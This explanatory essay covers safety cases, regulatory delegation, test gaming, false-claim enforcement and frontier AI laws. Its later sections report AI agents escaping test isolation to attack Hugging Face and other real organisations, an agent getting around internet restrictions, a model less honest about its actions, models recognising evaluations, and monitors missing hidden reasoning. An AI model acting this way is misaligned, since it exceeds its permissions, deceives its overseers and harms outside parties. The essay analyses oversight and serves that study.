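The Nimrod's safety case took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for its second version at more than £3 million. But most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than they thought, because engineers had modified the aircraft during that time, including adding equipment for refuelling in flight, and flights made before those changes couldn't show that the changes were safe.

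Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would think about what could go wrong. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to slides by UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after the review. It rejected the other four, including the new name.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

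In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to other evidence. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers assume that an accident has happened and work backwards to find out how it could have happened.

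Leveson also argues that safety belongs to the system as a whole, so engineers can't establish it by checking the parts. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. Investigators thought the most probable cause was a brief signal from sensors in its legs when the legs unfolded. The software would have treated the signal as a sign of landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software all behaved as their designers expected, but nobody had made sure that the software would ignore that signal.

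A defender can fairly reply that a good safety case includes a hazard analysis, and that the Nimrod's safety case was simply a bad one. But QinetiQ's role shows that a case can look complete, with an independent adviser's approval, when nobody has seriously tried to find flaws in it.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed one remedy, in which people writing a safety case gain confidence only by finding and eliminating defeaters, or reasons the case might fail. Adding favourable evidence would not help. Someone writing the hospital's case who had to list reasons the recheck might fail would probably have asked whether nurses and the model miss the same patients.

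The other remedy is a separate team whose job is to attack the case. A hospital could test this team by planting ten flaws in a draft and counting how many the team finds, but the result would apply only to the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant.

### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's inspectors

A challenger may hold back if the company she challenges pays her. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on the agency's behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US transportation department's inspector general. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

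In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software also act at low speed, but did not tell the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

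A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld a test result. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and didn't report it.

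Boeing also made the same mistake with its pilots that the hospital made with its nurses, so the parts of its safety case couldn't be combined. America's accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in isolation. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once. Evidence that pilots cope with an unintended activation can be combined with evidence that sensors occasionally fail only if someone tests pilots under the conditions that a failed sensor creates.

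In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did the FAA's work. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. These figures show that many of the people the FAA relied on did not feel free to object, though they don't show that pressure changed any particular decision.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation, because the FAA could not quickly hire enough engineers to do without it. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review their assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on novel features. The law also forbids managers to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. An expert panel required by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced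 the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay.

### Volkswagen and tests that the maker can predict

Regulators can also conduct a test themselves and still draw the wrong conclusion. They used to measure cars' emissions in a laboratory, where the cars were driven on rollers at a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared the car's speed, steering and other readings with that pattern, and ran the exhaust-cleaning system fully if they matched. On the road it cut the cleaning back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate for cars on the rollers, but they didn't show what the cars emitted on the road.

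Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, asked researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable instruments in the back. It expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The results, published in 2014, were as follows:

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit |
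|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below it |

The researchers could show that the cars broke the limit without examining the software, but they couldn't tell why from the measurements alone. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

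The European Union began work on a road test for emissions in 2011 and started requiring it for new models in September 2017. Testers drive in town, in the country and on motorways, within set limits on temperature and driving style. At first, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. Later rules lowered the road limit. The test is still partly predictable, but it has no fixed pattern of speeds that an engineer could write software to recognise.

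A company that can predict a test can build a product that passes it, sometimes without meaning to cheat. The tester should therefore choose the cases after the company has finalised the product, and make the test look like ordinary use. If the health inspectorate always sent the triage model 500 old records at midnight, the vendor could easily write a rule to recognise them. The inspectorate would do better to mix them in with real arrivals.

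Volkswagen's engineers had to program the deception themselves, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed models behave differently when aware of evaluation and oversight.

### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. Training counts as development, so a developer would need that explanation before the model was finished.

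Britain's AI Security Institute published a template in the same year for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks the model would have to complete in each case, and shows that it fails them. The list may be incomplete, and better prompts might bring out an ability the testers missed. A larger problem is that the strongest models can now help substantially with cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could hardly use this template for its best models. It has to argue instead that the models are not inclined to do harm or that its safeguards would stop them.

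In 2024, researchers from Apollo and other organisations sketched part of such an argument, for the claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe by secretly pursuing its own aims. They concluded that many of its assumptions had not yet been confidently met. Anthropic's risk reports, which METR has reviewed, are close to working examples, since Anthropic uses them to reason from tests and safeguards to a conclusion about how large the risk is.

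OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unexpectedly, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

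The Chinese journalist 卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure that OpenAI is introducing:

1. The training team argues that its methods won't teach the model to misbehave, that the model can't escape from its test environment, and that monitors would notice if it misbehaved.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
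3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. The run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A discovery that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report is the sort of deliberate search for defeaters that Leveson's criticism calls for. But its author and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, as the 737 MAX's inspectors worked for Boeing. If a dissenter's next promotion depends on the people waiting to start the run, she needs protection that a rule requiring her to write a report doesn't provide.

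OpenAI's board is supposed to provide some independence. Under the September guidelines, its Safety and Security Committee can see the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It says an internal advisory group and the committee "may" review and oversee these decisions, which leaves open how often they do.

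There is some evidence that bad test results can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a normal decision about a product that would not have been good for users, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. So we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do with a model that customers would like but that might be dangerous.

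### What outsiders can check, and what is missing

The four outside evaluators OpenAI named in November will examine parts of this evidence, and OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

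Time may limit outside investigators as much as access does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than their own.

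Besides the three claims described earlier, Apollo will test a fourth, that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to work against its developers. A clean record from internal use means little if the monitors can't detect that reasoning. All four claims could also be true of a model that recognises tests and has not yet had a good enough opportunity to work against its developers. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if outsiders can't repeat the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is currently fragile for both reasons.

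Nobody can be sure that a list of dangers is complete. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if the company fully carried them out, but he doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the habit of listing risks one by one. He would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would help because blocked attempts are evidence about the model, and recording them only as successful defences would obscure that evidence.

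The safeguards may also fail together. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm or raise the alarm. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Suppose each of two layers would stop 99 per cent of dangerous attempts. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But a model clever enough to escape its test environment may also be clever enough to keep its plan out of the reasoning that the monitors read, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. To tell which figure is closer, a reviewer would need to know how well the monitors catch the attempts that do escape. OpenAI's September guidelines list practices but do not provide a completed case with that evidence.

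## Law and what follows when a claim is false

If an inspector found that the triage model misses 3 critical patients in 100 instead of the claimed 1, the company would have to repay a year's fee under its agreement with the hospital. Most customers have no such agreement, so the law determines what happens to a company that makes a false claim.

In many countries a seller that misleads its customers breaks the law, whatever it sells. A regulator can compare an advertisement with the evidence for it without knowing how the product works.

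### Two advertising cases

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3 per cent accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case against it in 2025. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the tool's model. They developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on summaries of academic articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3 per cent came from their tests on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but never tested it on such writing.

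The students had also published results for the model on non-academic text. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI writing. The FTC's April announcement described the lower figure as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, which made the tool sound slightly worse than it was. If both figures came from one test with equal amounts of each kind of writing, the model must have classified about 96 per cent of the human texts correctly. The tool was still far less accurate than advertised, and it was bad at detecting AI writing, the job customers were paying for.

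American law also forbids a company to make a performance claim without adequate evidence at the time, so the FTC didn't have to establish the true accuracy of Workado's tool. Workado would have broken the law even if later tests had supported its figure. This rule suits black boxes well because it makes the seller produce the evidence.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out what the company had to do:

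- make no claim about how well its AI detectors work without competent and reliable evidence
- keep that evidence, and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim
- email eligible customers about the settlement
- report to the FTC on its compliance after one year and for three years after that

The commissioners unanimously approved the final order in August 2025, and most of it lasts 20 years. It requires no fine or refunds, although the FTC can seek penalties if Workado breaks it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) points out that the standard for "competent and reliable" evidence about AI is still developing. An honest company may therefore not know how much testing is enough.

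The second case came closer to the triage example. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records, and advertised a rate of "severe hallucinations" (serious invented statements) below 0.001 per cent, or fewer than 1 in 100,000. To support that figure by the rule of three, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were deceptive, and the two sides settled in September 2024.

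Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). For five years, the figures in its advertising must match an independent auditor's findings. The company must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, and answer the attorney general's questions within 30 days.

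Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its stated rate was accurate. The settlement didn't determine whether the rate was accurate, so the hospitals using the product still didn't know how often it made errors. The requirement for an auditor was probably more useful to them than a fine, since it could eventually give them an error rate they could trust.

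Both companies got into trouble because they published a number. If Workado had called its tool "impressively accurate", the FTC would have found it much harder to show that the claim was false.

### Rules for the largest developers

Three American states require AI developers to make certain claims. Their laws cover "frontier" models, trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws concern catastrophes, which California defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They would not cover a triage model that harmed patients one at a time, even if its total harm were greater.

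The table shows the position in December 2026, with the European Union's AI Act for comparison.

| Law | What a large developer must disclose | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | The attorney general can sue, but no audit is compulsory | $1 million per violation |
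| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | A state oversight office and the attorney general; no audit is compulsory | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, with the main duties from 2028) | Much the same as New York, plus an audit report | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
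| EU, AI Act (fines possible since August 2026) | Technical documentation and, for models that pose "systemic risk", risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission, which can test models itself or appoint experts | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it protects the model from theft. The company must follow its framework and can be fined if it doesn't. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

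SB 53 also forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer writes that its safeguards stop a model from helping to make biological weapons, and a researcher gets past them a month later. The exception would probably protect the company if careful tests had supported the statement, but probably not if it had run no tests, however sincerely its executives believed the statement.

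Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also added the exception for good faith. The law kept civil penalties, although Seth and Sankarapu write that it "dropped" those of SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. But the penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the EU's rule, the same company could be fined $600 million.

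California's SB 53 relies partly on employees to alert the attorney general when a statement is false. It protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. However, this provision doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would do little to help the OpenAI staff who feared speaking to them.

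Illinois adds a regular audit by someone with expertise in frontier models, who must examine both the company's compliance and its internal controls, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

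Those rules forbid the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could get a clean report every year.

The European Commission has more power to investigate directly. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and ask for access to the model's source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

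Seth and Sankarapu distinguish satisfying a law from showing that a claim is true. A company may satisfy a law with documents and its own declaration, while outsiders lack the access to test what it declared. They compared seven sets of rules and recommendations, including SB 53 and the AI Act, with the access that independent evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. Under each of the seven, that access left at least one type of claim unverified. Singapore's voluntary testing scheme came closest, because it breaks broad principles into specific tests, but it still left claims about hidden objectives unverified.

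They also expect the mismatch to last, because companies want to release products quickly, governments want their own industries to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to run than examinations of a model's internals. All three favour behavioural tests, and once a law accepts these tests as evidence, later laws tend to use the same standard. They offer this as a reason to expect the pattern, not as proof of its cause.

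### Whether punishment makes companies claim less

Participants in a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that companies worried about making a false statement on catastrophic risk may say nothing about it. The same worry applies to any penalty for false claims, and simple arithmetic shows when it is justified.

Suppose the triage company is 95 per cent sure that its model misses fewer than 1 critical patient in 100. Advertising this would earn it £100,000. If the claim is false, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught and paying £5 million. Its expected penalty is

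*chance the claim is false* × *chance of getting caught* × *penalty* = 0.05 × 0.5 × £5,000,000 = £125,000

The company therefore keeps quiet about a claim that is very probably true. If further tests made the company 99 per cent sure of the claim, the expected penalty would fall to £25,000, and it would gain by advertising as long as the tests cost less than £75,000. So a penalty can lead a company to gather better evidence or to keep quiet, and keeping quiet becomes more likely when evidence is expensive. The company could also promise fewer than 2 misses in 100, which would be less impressive but safer.

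A good-faith exception reduces the fear of being punished for honest mistakes. It also makes enforcement harder, because the attorney general has to argue about what was reasonable as well as what was true.

The law can also penalise silence. SB 53 does this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, and a report with each new model. But developers still have an incentive to make vague commitments, because the law fines them for breaking their own frameworks. A company that promises to "consider appropriate measures" runs less risk of a fine than one that promises to stop training at a stated threshold. A duty to make claims works best when the law also specifies the measure, for example by requiring every triage company to publish its rate of missed critical patients using the same definition.

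Someone other than the company has to set that measure. Health inspectors could set both the definition and the highest acceptable rate, and the company would then gain nothing by making modest claims. But inspectors need to know what to ask for. They can define a missed patient fairly easily, but there is no agreed test yet for whether a frontier model would resist its developer's control. A standard written too early could also lead companies to work towards a measure that soon becomes irrelevant.

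Liability for harm avoids the problem in a different way, because an injured person can sue whether or not the company claimed anything. The company then has a reason to make the product safer instead of just describing it more carefully. But a black box can make these cases hard to win. Suppose a faulty update raises the triage model's miss rate from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Of every three critical patients it now misses, it would have missed two anyway. If nobody can tell which of the three the fault harmed, the chance that it harmed any particular one is only one in three. Civil courts usually require proof that the fault more likely than not caused the patient's harm, so all three could lose, even though the company has harmed someone.

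Courts can ease this burden without making the model public. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The injured person may still need to show that the defect caused the injury, although the court can presume this too when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

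Liability comes too late for the worst harms. A company can't fully compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so it may take less care than it would if it had to pay in full.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have had a defence if someone sued over harm the model caused. This would have rewarded developers for meeting outside standards, but injured people could have lost their case because a certifier was too lenient. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required developers to have an audit.

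### Promises without penalties

Companies can also make commitments that no law requires. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles increasingly dangerous models, and removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

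A serious argument for withdrawing the pledge is that if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful may end up with the most capable models. But the pledge was meant for exactly the situation in which pausing would hurt the company. Outsiders who had relied on it could do nothing when Anthropic withdrew it, though they could see that it was gone because the policy was public.

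SB 53 wouldn't necessarily prevent a similar retreat. It requires a developer to follow its current framework, but the developer may weaken that framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The White House accord of September 2026 has even less force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that hires a weak auditor, or none, would face criticism and might displease the president.

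A voluntary promise can still have legal effects if a company advertises it. American consumer law covers misleading statements about a company's practices as well as its products, so a developer that advertised independent audits it never commissioned could face FTC action. Customers and lenders can also apply pressure. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss insurance, procurement and investors as possible ways to spread audits. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy an unaudited model, and its insurer could charge it more if it bought one.

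### When test agents reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 disproved one of developers' most basic safety assumptions, that AI agents under test could not affect anyone outside the test.

METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test of hacking ability were exchanging messages with each other, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had treated the agents as isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

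Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The earliest of these tests was in April. In September OpenAI found that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
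| What the developer had assumed | The agents were isolated | The tests could not reach real organisations | The restrictions blocked outside services |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later identified its agents | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What followed | Reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research; a two-week pause in some training | Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests and some training | OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models |

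The companies lost time to the pauses, but they decided whether to pause and when to resume. Outside the companies, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and an FTC official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it can't simply have been a response to that disclosure.

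SB 53 might not have required a report. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and breaking into another company's computers need not cause any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking ability is such an evaluation when the agents attack a target that nobody gave them. Legislators had also narrowed some definitions from an earlier version of the bill to cover only incidents that result in actual harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

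The ban on false statements may matter more in future. Before July, a developer that described its test systems as isolated could plausibly say that it believed this on reasonable grounds. After three isolation failures at two leading companies, a developer that makes the same statement without checking would find it much harder to call its belief reasonable.
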